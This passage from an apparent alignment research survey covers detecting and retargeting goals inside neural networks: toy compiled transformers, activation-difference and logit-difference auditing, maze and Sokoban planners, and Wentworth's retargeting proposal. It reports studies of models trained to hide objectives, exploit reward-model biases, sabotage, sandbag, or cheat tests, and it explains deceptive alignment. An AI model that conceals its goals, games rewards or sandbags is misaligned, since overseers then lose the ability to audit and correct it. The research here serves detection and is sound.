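The researcher also subtracted the weight change from the original model, hoping to get a model that would minimize the second reward. The resulting model showed no sign of doing so, even after some retraining to repair the damage. The researcher later thought the test had wrongly assumed a linear relationship between weights and rewards.

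That assumption fails even in version 1, where the weight change isolates the goal perfectly. Going from goal E to goal D changes the "E" weight from 1 to 0 and the "D" weight from 0 to 1. Subtracting this change from the goal-E network gives an "E" weight of 2 and a "D" weight of −1. But the network doesn't treat −1 as "avoid D", because the final comparison determines whether it approaches or avoids its target, and that comparison hasn't changed.

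The researcher next proposed training copies of the model on many different second rewards and averaging the weight changes, so that the irrelevant changes might cancel out.

Comparing activations has worked better, at least for language models that researchers have fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference

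δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before)

where hⱼ is the activation vector at token j in a middle layer. They interpreted δⱼ in two ways. They inserted it into a short prompt to see which words the model would predict, and they added it to the activations while the model was writing. One of their models had been fine-tuned only on number sequences, which had given it a preference for cats. The first method produced words such as "cat" and "kitty". With the second, a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist got an answer about a cat café.

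An AI agent with these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. The best agent without them did so for 39%, although it could ask ten times as many questions.

The fine-tuned model adds the average difference whatever the text is about, much like the constant in version 1's slot. Minder and colleagues suspect the difference comes from overfitting, since all the fine-tuning documents share a topic. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, their agents no longer reliably identified even the general topic. Broad training for chat left little or no trace. Goals that develop during ordinary training may therefore be much harder to find this way.

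Averaging over prompts would also miss the goal in version 2. The goal-E and goal-D networks have no slot, so their activations are the same until the sweep begins, when each marks the nodes around its own goal. If D and E are equally common at every position in the prompts, these differences cancel out. A researcher would have to compare the two networks one prompt at a time.

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare the models' outputs instead. At each point in a set of ordinary texts, they subtract the original model's logit (its score before softmax) for each possible next token from the fine-tuned model's. They list the tokens whose logits rose most at each point, then count how often each token is listed. This method beat that of Minder and colleagues at every mixture of fine-tuning text and unrelated text they tried, including one with twice as much unrelated text.

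Counting outputs also works for the five-node network. On the example graph, the goal-E network's moves from its four possible starts are C, A, E and B, and the goal-D network's are B, D, A and C. Both networks output A, B and C once each, so they differ only in that the first outputs E and the second outputs D. All three versions make the same moves on this graph, so the comparison would reveal the goal in any of them.

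Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to the no-variation problem in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. For each of four language models, they examined 20 copies fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. A token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations before the user's message are the same whatever the user writes. A probe trained on those activations from one model would have no variation to learn from.

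Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from each copy's and passed the difference to a network trained to describe activations in words. The descriptions often contained the copy's secret word, and the tokens before the user's message were the most informative. A few of these successes mean little, because "book" appeared in the descriptions of all the copies, including those with a different secret.

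The method did worse on models fine-tuned on harmful advice, where an auditor has to recognize a general tendency rather than a single word. An agent using it had an average grade of 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for one using the method of Minder and colleagues and 1.80 for one that could only ask questions.

Researchers comparing models also need to check where a difference comes from. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a procedure for checking whether fine-tuning introduced a feature. Researchers take a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model and train it further in three stages: on the original model with the new data, on the fine-tuned model with the old data, and on the fine-tuned model with the new data. Features that appear only in the last stage probably come from the fine-tuning.

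All these methods need a similar model that lacks the goal. A researcher can easily build one for a compiled network, and for a language model can usually use the version before fine-tuning. If the goal developed during the original training, the researcher would need a copy saved before it developed.

### Reading the weights

If a network has a stored goal, its weights specify that goal even if its activations never vary with it. In a small compiled network, a person could find the goal by hand. The embedding table shows which dimension stands for each token. In version 1, a single weight puts a constant into the slot's "E" dimension. In version 2, several parts of the network read the dimensions for all five tokens, but the three parts that determine the goal read only E's. In version 3, the table leads from D to B, A, C and then E, which has no row because the network stops there.

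This becomes impractical for larger networks, so researchers have tried to automate it. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled them with Tracr, and trained a transformer to recover the programs from the weights. On 1,000 new programs, 26% of the recovered programs matched the original exactly, and 73% gave the same outputs as the original on the test inputs, whether or not the code matched.

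Baker (2023), in *Inverse Tracr*, had tried the same thing on longer programs. His decompiler got 73% of the individual program tokens right, but only 0.4% of whole programs. Part of the gap between the two projects' results may be because Baker's decompiler predicts the whole program at once, whereas Thurnherr and Riesen's predicts one token at a time and can use the tokens it has already predicted.

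The share of correct tokens can be a misleading measure of whether a decompiled program reveals the goal, because the program could have every token right except the one that names the target.

Neither project tested a stored goal, and the way they represent programs could make one hard to identify. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler chooses element-wise functions from a fixed list, so it could report `tokens == "E"` only if that exact test were on the list. The list would need a separate entry for every possible goal. Baker's program generator does put constants into some operations, but his printed examples show only the type of operation, such as "subtract", without the number. A decompiler that described version 2 that way would show that the network compares tokens with something, but wouldn't identify it as E.

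Baker also found that element-wise operations were the hardest to recover, because Tracr can combine several of them in one MLP. The goal in version 2 starts out as one of these operations, and version 3 consists almost entirely of them. The full five-node program takes about two dozen operations, which is also too long for Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler, since their programs have at most 12 lines.

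Trained weights are even harder to read. Baker compressed some compiled networks and trained others from scratch to imitate compiled ones layer by layer. Token accuracy fell to 66% for the compressed networks and 60% for the trained ones, and the decompiler didn't fully recover any trained network's program. Even these networks were trained in a much more orderly way than an ordinary language model is. For now, reading the weights could expose all three versions in a small compiled network, but the automatic tools haven't been shown to do this.

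### Auditing for a hidden objective

An auditor can use any of these methods, but the simplest evidence is the model's behavior. If the auditor already knows that the five-node network takes shortest paths to a single node, two prompts are enough to identify the goal of any of the three versions. For example, if the network moves from A to C, its goal must be C or E. If it then moves from C to E, its goal must be E.

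Nobody can list all the possible goals of a language model, and the model may have learned to conceal the one it has. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied this problem with an auditing game. They trained a language model to believe in 52 made-up biases of reward models, which score outputs during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate, even where it makes no sense. The model's objective was to exploit such biases, and the researchers also trained it to hide this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of auditors found it.

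Kocher and colleagues later applied Diff Mining to a public replication of this model. A single pass found words related to at least a third of the biases, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". Several of the highest-ranked tokens were forms of "AI", a clue to the biases' common theme. When they used Spanish or multilingual texts, names of colors also appeared, matching a bias that applies only to answers in Spanish. An auditor still has to interpret the words, since "chocolate" alone doesn't reveal that the model is trying to please a reward model.

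Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that can play it repeatedly and uncovered hidden goals in tests. Sheshadri and colleagues use this kind of agent to compare auditing tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or subtly favoring Russia's interests.

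They trained four models for each behavior, two on example conversations and two on documents that describe the behavior. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The agent gets ten guesses about each model and succeeds if any is right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool has another AI model write many openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that examine or change activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the same tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

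Sometimes a tool found the right evidence and the agent didn't use it. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Noisy tools could also distract the agent from questions that would have worked. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and now dated model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may narrow this gap.

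These results are limited evidence about search, because most of the 14 behaviors are habits or biases, and nobody has shown that any of the models runs an internal search for a target. A tool that finds a tendency to flatter people might miss the E in version 2. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow fine-tuning may make their models unusually easy to audit.

An audit's success also depends on how well a model conceals what it is doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's usual audit on models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. Kocher and colleagues describe another game, in which the auditors had to find models that deliberately did badly on certain tasks. They classified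 only one of five models correctly.

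## Retargeting a search by changing its goal

An auditor who finds a bad goal inside a model will probably want to replace it. The usual way is to train the model further and hope its goal changes along with its behavior. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth suggested the more direct approach of editing the goal itself and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

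Under the proposal, researchers first find the AI's internal concept of the goal they want it to pursue, such as what its user intends. They then find its internal search process and point the search at that concept, either by rewiring the search or by setting its input.

If this works, it removes the inner alignment problem, because researchers don't have to rely on training to produce the right inner objective. They still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. They would probably also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it is only partly formed, so that the AI doesn't become misaligned before they intervene.

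The post makes two assumptions: that the AI has a suitable concept, and that training gives it a general-purpose search, which can take many different goals. In practice the method needs a few more things to be true, and it is easier to test if we separate them into five premises:

1. The model contains a search that accepts different goals.
2. Researchers can find this search and the place where it reads its goal.
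3. The search's own terms can express the new goal.
4. Nothing else in the model is tuned to the old goal.
5. Researchers change the goal of the search as a whole, and not just the goal of some smaller search that it runs along the way.

*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024) makes a similar division. It works only on locating whatever sets the goal of the search, and leaves aside choosing a goal and finding out how the agent would encode it.

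### Changing the goal of the hand-built networks

When the five-node network reads its goal from the prompt, all five premises are true because the builder made them true. Changing the last token from E to D changes the network's first move from A, and so does patching the goal slot. These results confirm that the network works as designed, but they are little evidence that retargeting would work on a trained model, where any of the premises could be false.

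The networks with a stored goal are a better test. To switch from goal E to goal D, the builder must edit one stored vector in version 1, three parts of the network in version 2 and every row of the table in version 3. Since nothing from the old table is left, the change to version 3 replaces the network's contents rather than retargeting it.

Version 2 runs a search but doesn't read its goal from any single place. The builder can still change its goal from E to D by swapping the embeddings of D and E and swapping the two names in the output. The network still searches for the node it reads as E, which is now the node the prompt calls D. This works on any graph because, apart from the goal, the network treats all five nodes alike.

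The same swap fails in version 3. From A, the table still gives C because its rows depend on which nodes lie on the way to the old goal. So retargeting is harder when it takes more edits and when the rest of the network depends more on the old goal.

Even a network with a slot accepts only certain goals. If the builder writes several nodes into the slot at once, the sweep starts from all of them, and the network moves toward the nearest one. The slot can therefore express 31 goals of the form "reach any of these nodes", one for each nonempty set of nodes. It can't express "reach D, but stay away from C", because the rest of the circuit can't use such an instruction.

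Wentworth expects something similar in trained models. Researchers would probably have to write the target in the AI's internal language of concepts rather than pick one concept from a list. Wentworth guesses that "what the user intends" would be easier to express than "human values", and that experiments would be needed to show which targets are possible.

### Shah's objection about heuristics

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised two main objections in the comments on Wentworth's post. One is that retargeting needs very good interpretability tools, while other approaches can benefit from poor ones. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue against each other, and even a crude tool might let one point out that its opponent is thinking about making a pathogen.

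The other objection is that the AI systems we care about probably won't contain a retargetable search. Shah thinks the claim that they will is a very specific one about how intelligence works, and that the arguments for it are fairly weak. Search is also inefficient compared with heuristics, which are rules of thumb that avoid most of the work. A model that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is in coming up with those plans.

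Changing how the model scores its plans might not help much if the part that suggests them still aims at the old goal. Suppose one part of a network has learned to suggest routes toward E, and another part picks the best of ten suggestions. If researchers change only the scoring, so that it favors D, the network picks whichever of the ten routes toward E scores best for D.

Wentworth replied that search doesn't have to work that way. A*, for example, uses a heuristic to decide where to look first. Shah thinks this makes retargeting harder, because researchers would have to change the heuristic as well as the goal, and good heuristics are very specific to both the goal and the setting.

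### A search with out-of-date distances

A small example shows what happens when someone changes the goal but not the heuristic. Best-first search keeps a list of the nodes it has discovered and always expands the one that the heuristic estimates is closest to the goal. To expand a node, it checks whether the node is the goal and, if not, adds the node's neighbors to the list.

Suppose a version of the five-node network works this way and stores each node's distance from its goal, E. The graph is still the line D–B–A–C–E.

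| Node | Distance to E | Distance to D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 4 |

Now someone changes the goal test from E to D but leaves the stored distances to E in place. Starting at A, the search finds B and C. It expands C before B because C's stored distance is 1 and B's is 3. That leads it to E, which has a stored distance of 0 but is no longer the goal. It then goes back to B and finds D. In total it expands A, C, E, B and D, in that order. With the correct distances to D, it would expand only A, B and D.

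The out-of-date search still reaches the new goal, but it expands five nodes instead of the three it would need with the correct distances. This matters more if the network can't search for long. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a builder might allow only three expansions. The search would then stop after A, C and E, before finding D. If the network then moves toward the most promising node it has seen, it goes to E. A researcher who examined the goal test would find D there, yet the network would behave as if its goal had never changed.

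The search can also find a worse route. Suppose we add an edge between D and E and update the stored distances to E, so that C and D are one step from E, and A and B are two. Starting at A, with D as the goal, the search expands C, then E, then D, and returns the three-step route A–C–E–D without trying the two-step route through B.

The waste grows with the size of the graph. Suppose ten corridors start at A, each ten nodes long, with D at the end of one and E at the end of another. With correct distances to D, the search expands 11 nodes. With distances to E, it first goes to the end of E's corridor, then explores the other nine one level at a time, because nodes at the same depth are equally far from E. It expands between 93 and 101 nodes, depending on how it breaks ties. A search without a heuristic would expand between 92 and 101, so using a heuristic for the wrong goal is about as inefficient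 here as using none.

### Stockfish and its endgame table

Another commenter on Wentworth's post makes the same argument about the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish searches, but it also relies on specialized heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win. These heuristics would be no help if the goal were instead to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. Its endgame table, which stores results for positions with only a few pieces left, would be useless too, and someone would probably have to compute a new one.

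The pawn goal isn't a very good example, since a player starts with eight pawns and can never get more, but the argument also works for a sensible goal, such as keeping as many pawns as possible until the end of the game. The endgame table is much like version 3 of the five-node network. The procedure that produced the table may still be useful for a new goal, but the table's entries are not.

The commenter expects training to favor specialized algorithms, because heuristics can make a program many times faster. They compare quicksort, an efficient sorting method, with sorting by random search. Shuffling ten items at random until they are in order takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average, whereas quicksort needs about 24 comparisons.

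Others in the thread doubted that this defeats the proposal. One agreed that specialized algorithms are faster but said that such narrow systems wouldn't be the general AI that poses most of the danger. Another thought that a retargeted AI could pursue human values inefficiently and still do well enough. The first commenter answered that efficiency matters even with moderate competition, because the gap could be very large. Another commenter pointed out that finding the search and its target would be valuable even if nobody could edit them, because developers could restart training, adjust it, and check the target as soon as one appeared.

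### Heuristics that change with the goal

Wentworth answers the problem of heuristics by arguing that a search can generate them as needed. One way is relaxation, which means ignoring some of a problem's constraints to get an easier problem. In a maze, if we ignore the walls, the shortest route to any target is a straight line. The length of that line is a useful estimate of the distance to the target in the real maze.

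We can add this to the best-first example by giving each node a position p on a line: −2 for D, −1 for B, 0 for A, 1 for C and 2 for E. Instead of storing distances, the network estimates them with

h(n) = |p(n) − p(g)|

where n is a node and g is whatever the goal slot holds. When someone changes the slot from E to D, the goal test and the heuristic change together, and the search expands A, B and D.

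The fourth premise, that nothing else is tuned to the old goal, can hold in a network with heuristics, but only if the heuristics get the goal from the same place as the goal test. The backward sweep in the original five-node network also does this. It works out every node's distance from the current goal on each run, so it has no old distances to correct, but it has to sweep the graph every time.

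Wentworth also argues that many heuristics depend on the environment rather than the goal. Straight-line distance is one, since it works for any two points in the maze. Another might be a subgoal that is useful for almost any goal.

This seems right for many heuristics, but there are exceptions. A maze solver that has learned to skip dead ends will save time with most targets, but it may never find a target that is moved into a dead end. The heuristic has no explicit goal, but it is still tuned to the kinds of goals the solver had before.

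Neither side can settle this by argument alone, because the answer depends on how trained models get their heuristics. A model could compute them from the current goal, store the results for a goal it had in training, or do both.

### Which call to change

Shah then distinguished two kinds of AI system. In one, the whole system is a search with one fixed goal, and Shah saw no reason training wouldn't fill it with heuristics for that goal. In the other, search is a subroutine. The rest of the system works out useful subgoals, passes them to the subroutine and carries out the plans it returns.

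Wentworth had roughly the second kind in mind, but with the search itself choosing many of the subgoals. A search can split a problem into smaller ones and call itself on each. Researchers should therefore change only the "outermost call", the one for the overall goal, and let the search keep choosing its own subgoals.

Suppose a planner on the five-node graph starts at A with C as its goal. Researchers want it to go to E instead, but there is now a locked door between C and E, and the key is at D. If they change only the outermost goal, the planner calls its search with D as the goal, fetches the key and goes on to E. If they force the goal slot to hold E on every call, the search for the key also returns a route to E, so the planner reaches the door without the key and gets stuck. The opposite mistake is to change the goal of only one inner call, which might send the planner on a single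 detour before it returns to its old goal.

The hand-built network can't test this premise, because it makes only one call. In a trained model, the same circuit might handle the outermost call and all the inner ones, so researchers would have to find both the search and whatever distinguishes one call from another.

Shah asked why training wouldn't already have hardcoded reward as the overall goal if that goal could be hardcoded. After Wentworth explained the recursion, Shah accepted that a trained model could plausibly have this structure and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. But Shah still expects real systems to be more tuned to the tasks they were trained on and to rely less on search.

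The two also disagree about retargeting a person's search. Wentworth thinks that someone who fully understood an adult's brain and could edit it could do this, because people already take on all sorts of tasks at work and figure out how to do them. The edited person would be quite unlike a normal human, though, pursuing one goal single-mindedly, while most people spend little of their time on deliberate search. Shah doesn't expect such retargeting to be easy.

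### Redirecting a maze network

Some evidence comes from trained networks. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in a 5×5 area at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes ignores it and heads for the top right.

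About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 with high values where the cheese was. To check that the network uses these channels, they replaced the 11 channels' values with those from a different maze and looked at the network's preferred move where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels mainly carry the cheese's location, but they have some other influence too.

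Next, they tried to send the network to a place they chose. Of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network, they set only one to a high value, at the matching place on the map. In many mazes, the network went there and ignored the cheese.

They measured success by the probability that the network takes each correct step on the direct path to the chosen square, using the geometric mean over the path. In 13×13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Because these are per-step probabilities, the network would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only 1.3% of the time at 0.647 and 2.6% of the time at 0.695. The measure is strict, since the network can still reach the square after a wrong turn.

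Putting the cheese itself on the square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of tracking the cheese that they didn't find. This is a practical problem for the second premise, because researchers may find one place where the network reads its goal without finding all of them.

The network was also less likely to go to targets farther from its usual path to the top right. The edit raised the probability of reaching the target at every distance, but it competed with a preference that the researchers hadn't removed. This looks like a failure of the fourth premise, although the leftover preference may be a second goal rather than a heuristic for the first.

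In another experiment, they made a vector by subtracting a network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector while the network ran made it much less likely to go to the cheese, and it often behaved as if the cheese weren't there. Adding the vector had no effect. They made a similar vector for the top-right corner. Adding that one drew the network toward the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the network away. If the vectors only set how strongly the network pursued a target, adding and subtracting should both have changed its behavior.

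The edits to the cheese channels changed the target's location, as if the cheese had been moved, which is similar to changing the last token in the five-node prompt. They didn't give the network a new criterion, such as avoiding the cheese. The corner vector comes closer to doing that because it may strengthen one of the network's two goals, but the network already had that goal.

The study doesn't show that the network searches, either. A network could go toward the highest point on an internal map without planning a route. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) describes a possible example. The project, inspired by Wentworth's proposal, tried to find and change a small agent's goals. According to *Searching for Goals*, another write-up of the project, the agent had goal-dependent reflexes that were at least partly retargetable, but no retargetable long-term reasoning.

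### Changing the plans of Sokoban players

The evidence for search is better in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one such network. For each square, one probe predicts the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if at all. Another predicts the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Together, the predictions form a map of the network's plan. The plan grows forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and it improves when the network gets extra time before its first move.

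A probe has a vector of weights w for each possible answer, such as "left" or "never". To change the plan at a square, Bush and colleagues added the vector for the answer they wanted to the network's activations g there:

g′ = g + w

The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. They added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. The edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. They tested this on 200 levels with two routes for the player and 200 with two routes for a box, and compared the results with those of vectors from random probes.

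| Route changed | Success with trained probes | Success with random probes |
|---|---|---|
| the player's | 90.1–98.8% | 27.8–33.7% |
| a box's | 56.2–80.6% | 4.1–31.5% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. Random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their results varied a lot between probes, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the short route in any way. But the trained probes did much better in every layer.

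These edits changed the network's plan, making it take a worse route to the same goal. By definition, an edit succeeded only if every box still ended up on a target.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) shows that the plan of another network of the same type can be read without probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold the planned paths of the player and the boxes. For example, one channel has high values on squares from which a box will be pushed down. Repeatedly erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the network's success rate by 57.6%. Doing this to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

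They also edited channels to make the player choose a different move, and tested this on 10,000 moves:

| What they edited | How often the move changed as intended |
|---|---|
| channels that pass the next move to the output | 99.7% |
| channels that pick the next move from the plan | 98.9% |
| planned paths of boxes and player | 88.1% |
| planned paths of boxes only | 86.3% |
| planned paths of the player only | 53.2% |

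The highest scores are the least informative about goals, because the first two groups of channels hold little more than the next move, and editing them is close to overwriting the network's answer. Editing the paths changes the plan. The score for the player's path is low partly because that path only matters when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test also counted moves when the player was. Earlier probes scored lower, with 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the player. Taufeeque and colleagues say this is because the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

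Another eight channels mostly represent the locations of targets and other objects, but the scored edits didn't include them. Writing a false target into these channels would be the closest equivalent to the maze experiment, and would test whether this planner builds a new plan for a new location.

Taufeeque and colleagues also changed some weights to make the search reach farther, without changing its goal. The network had trained only on 10×10 levels, and on much larger ones its plans faded before they reached the target. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend plans by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels of up to 25×25, up from 15×15. Larger factors could make its plans chaotic.

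They call the network a mesa-optimizer and say they can point to both its planning process and its learned value function, which scores possible plans. Their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a little more cautiously call the latter "sort of a value function". The network is good evidence that training can produce a search that handles different target locations, but not that it can produce one that accepts any goal, which Wentworth's proposal needs.

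None of these Sokoban edits gave the network a new criterion, and one of Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments suggests why that could be hard. In training, each step slightly reduced the network's reward, so it learned to prefer short routes. But its plans don't seem to record their length, so there may be no length variable that researchers could edit to make it prefer long routes. The plans grow by a few squares at a time, and the network usually follows the first one to connect a box to a target, which is usually a short one.

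To test this, the researchers started the network with two partial plans, one for a route of 13 squares and one for a route of 7. When both plans were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer route. When the longer plan was three squares short and the shorter plan was two squares short, it chose the shorter route. The preference for short routes comes from how fast plans grow, and the network needs the weights that make them grow in order to plan at all.

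## Which design makes a better test for detectors

The best test network depends on how the probe could fail. A network that reads its goal from the prompt is best for finding out whether a new probe works at all. A probe that works there might still miss a goal that isn't in the prompt, and testing for that requires a network with a goal stored in its weights.

A single five-node network with its goal in the prompt gives 20 different runs on the example graph, the line D–B–A–C–E, one for each pair of different start and goal nodes. The goal token gives the correct label for each run. With stored goals, the builder has to compile five networks to get the same runs. Putting the goal in the prompt also lets the two prompts in a patching experiment differ in a single token, so any change in the first move must come from that token.

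This test's weakness is that the prompt contains the answer. A tool can score 100% by recovering the last token and still be useless on a model whose goal nobody typed in. Inner objectives are worrying because users didn't supply them, may not know about them and can't swap them for others. A goal stored in the weights has these same features. If a builder picks one of the five goals at random and compiles it in, an auditor can't tell which one from the prompt.

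### Internalizing an objective and modelling it

Hubinger and colleagues make a distinction that seems to favor the stored goal. They say a mesa-optimizer can either internalize or model the base objective, the standard by which training selects it. If it internalizes the base objective, training adjusts its own objective until the two reliably agree. If it only models the base objective, it knows what that objective is but may still have a different one of its own. It might then do well in training only to keep training from changing its objective, which they call deceptive alignment.

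Training builds an internalized objective into the model, but a model could instead learn about the base objective from its input. Hubinger and colleagues expect the model to represent the base objective differently in that case, and potentially less stably.

The distinction between internalizing a goal and modeling it applies to the base objective, not to every target a network might have, so it is not the same as the distinction between a goal in the weights and a goal in the prompt. Suppose training rewards a network for reaching whatever exit the prompt names. A network that has fully internalized this objective must still read the exit from the prompt, as the original five-node network does. A network with E stored in its weights has internalized a different goal.

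The route by which information enters a model also doesn't determine whether it is part of the model's objective. Hubinger and colleagues mention in a footnote that training can put information about the base objective into a model without making it part of the model's own objective, for example as expectations about which tasks are likely. A model could also learn about the base objective from its input, and training could then make the model's own objective "point to" that information. They call this corrigible alignment. Such a model may be simpler to describe than one with a fully internalized objective, because it can look up parts of the objective on each run, though this takes extra computation.

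A detector therefore has to show that the search uses the objective. Finding information about the objective or tracing where it came from isn't enough.

### A fixed goal can be the right one

Suppose the five-node graph is a map for a cleaning robot, the charger is at E, and a network's only job is to return the robot to the charger. The networks with E in their weights then do what their owner wants. An auditor who reports that such a network stores E as a goal is right, but calling the network misaligned would be a false alarm.

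"Fixed" describes how a network stores its goal, while "divergent" means that the goal differs from another one, such as the base objective. A compiled network has no base objective, so the builder has to write down what the network is meant to do and compare its goal with that.

To test for divergence, the builder needs a network that does its job on some prompts and pursues something else on others. The mixed circuit below is another made-up example. Its job is to reach the exit named in the prompt, but its weights make it go to a node marked as having gold.

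### An exit in the prompt and gold in the weights

Each prompt now has 11 tokens. Positions 0 to 7 still hold the edges, position 8 the start, position 9 the exit, and position 10 the node with the gold. The gold token, like the edges, describes the map, whereas the exit token is an instruction.

In the first attention layer, one head copies the exit into an exit slot and another copies the gold node into a gold slot. An ordinary goal-in-the-prompt network compares each token with the exit slot to decide where the backward sweep starts. The mixed network compares each token with the gold slot instead, and the rest of the program is the same.

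The mixed network's activations still contain the name of the exit, but its search doesn't use it. This makes the network a crude version of a model that has information about the base objective but pursues something else. It isn't deceptive, because it has no information about training to plan around.

We call the prompts in which the gold is at the exit "training graphs", although nobody trains a compiled network. They correspond to the mazes in which every door is red. The example graph gives 20 of these prompts, and the two networks make the same move on all of them because both slots hold the same node.

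On the test graph, the exit is at D and the gold is at E. With start A, the prompt is `A B A C B D C E A D E`.

| | Ordinary network | Mixed network |
|---|---|---|
| exit slot | D | D |
| gold slot | E | E |
| marked in r0 | D | E |
| marked in r1 | D, B | E, C |
| first move from A | B | C |

Even when the exit and the gold are at different nodes, the two networks often make the same first move. The example graph allows 60 prompts in which the start, exit and gold are all at different nodes. The first moves differ only in the 20 where the start lies between the exit and the gold, so an auditor who tries one of the 60 at random and looks only at the first move has a one in three chance of noticing the difference. Following the network until it stops always exposes the difference, because it stops at the gold.

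The training graphs can also mislead researchers who use tools that look inside the network. A probe trained to predict the exit on these graphs can read it from the gold slot. If a researcher patches the gold slot from a run with exit E into a run with exit D, the network moves toward E, which seems to confirm that the slot holds the exit. Only prompts like the test graph show that it holds something else.

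### A matched set of five networks

A single network can't show whether a tool responds to a goal or to the way the builder stored it. For that, a builder could compile several networks that make the same moves on some shared prompts and differ inside. The set proposed here is not a published benchmark, and nobody has run these tests. It has five members:

- **Prompt goal:** the sweep starts from the node in the exit slot.
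- **Stored vector:** the sweep starts from the node in a third slot, which always holds E.
- **Merged matrices:** the weights that start the sweep connect directly to E's token dimension.
- **Table:** the network looks up stored first moves toward E on the example graph.
- **Mixed circuit:** the sweep starts from the node in the gold slot.

All five networks accept the 11-token prompts and have an exit slot and a gold slot, even if nothing reads them. On the example graph with both the exit and the gold at E, all five move from A to C, from B to A, from C to E and from D to B, so their behavior on these four prompts doesn't distinguish them.

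The auditor then examines runs in which the edges, the exit and the gold vary independently. Every network has an exit slot, so a probe for the exit should score 100% on all of them and can't distinguish them. Overwriting the slots, or probing for distances from each candidate node, should give results that differ between networks. The last two columns show mistakes to watch for.

| Network | Slot that controls the move | Distances that a probe reads best | False alarm | Missed goal |
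|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt goal | exit slot | from the exit | "fixed goal E", after runs that all had exit E | "no goal", because the exit is just a word in the prompt |
| Stored vector | third slot | from E | "misaligned", if its job is to reach E | "seeks the exit", because a probe can read it |
| Merged matrices | none | from E | "misaligned", if its job is to reach E | "no goal", because no slot controls the move |
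| Table | none | none | "searches for E" | "doesn't lead to E", because it has no search |
| Mixed circuit | gold slot | from the gold | "fixed goal E", after runs that all had gold at E | "seeks the exit", after runs with gold at the exit |

The builder has to tell the auditor what job the networks are meant to do. If the job is to reach the exit, the three networks that always head for E diverge from it whenever the exit is not at E. If the job is to reach E, those three do it correctly on the example graph, but the prompt-goal network diverges whenever the exit is not at E, and the mixed circuit diverges whenever the gold is not at E.

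Edits can distinguish the table from a search. Changing the stored vector from E to D changes the network's response at all four starts, since it now heads for D from A, B and C and stays at D. Changing one row of the table, by contrast, changes only one move.

The closest published precedent, *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026), uses the same contrast. It compares a lookup table with a shared rule by counting the independent small changes each allows in a model's predictions. For addition modulo a prime p, the table allows p²(p − 1) and the rule allows p − 1. With p = 5, the table allows 100 and the rule allows 4, even though both give the same answers with the same confidence.

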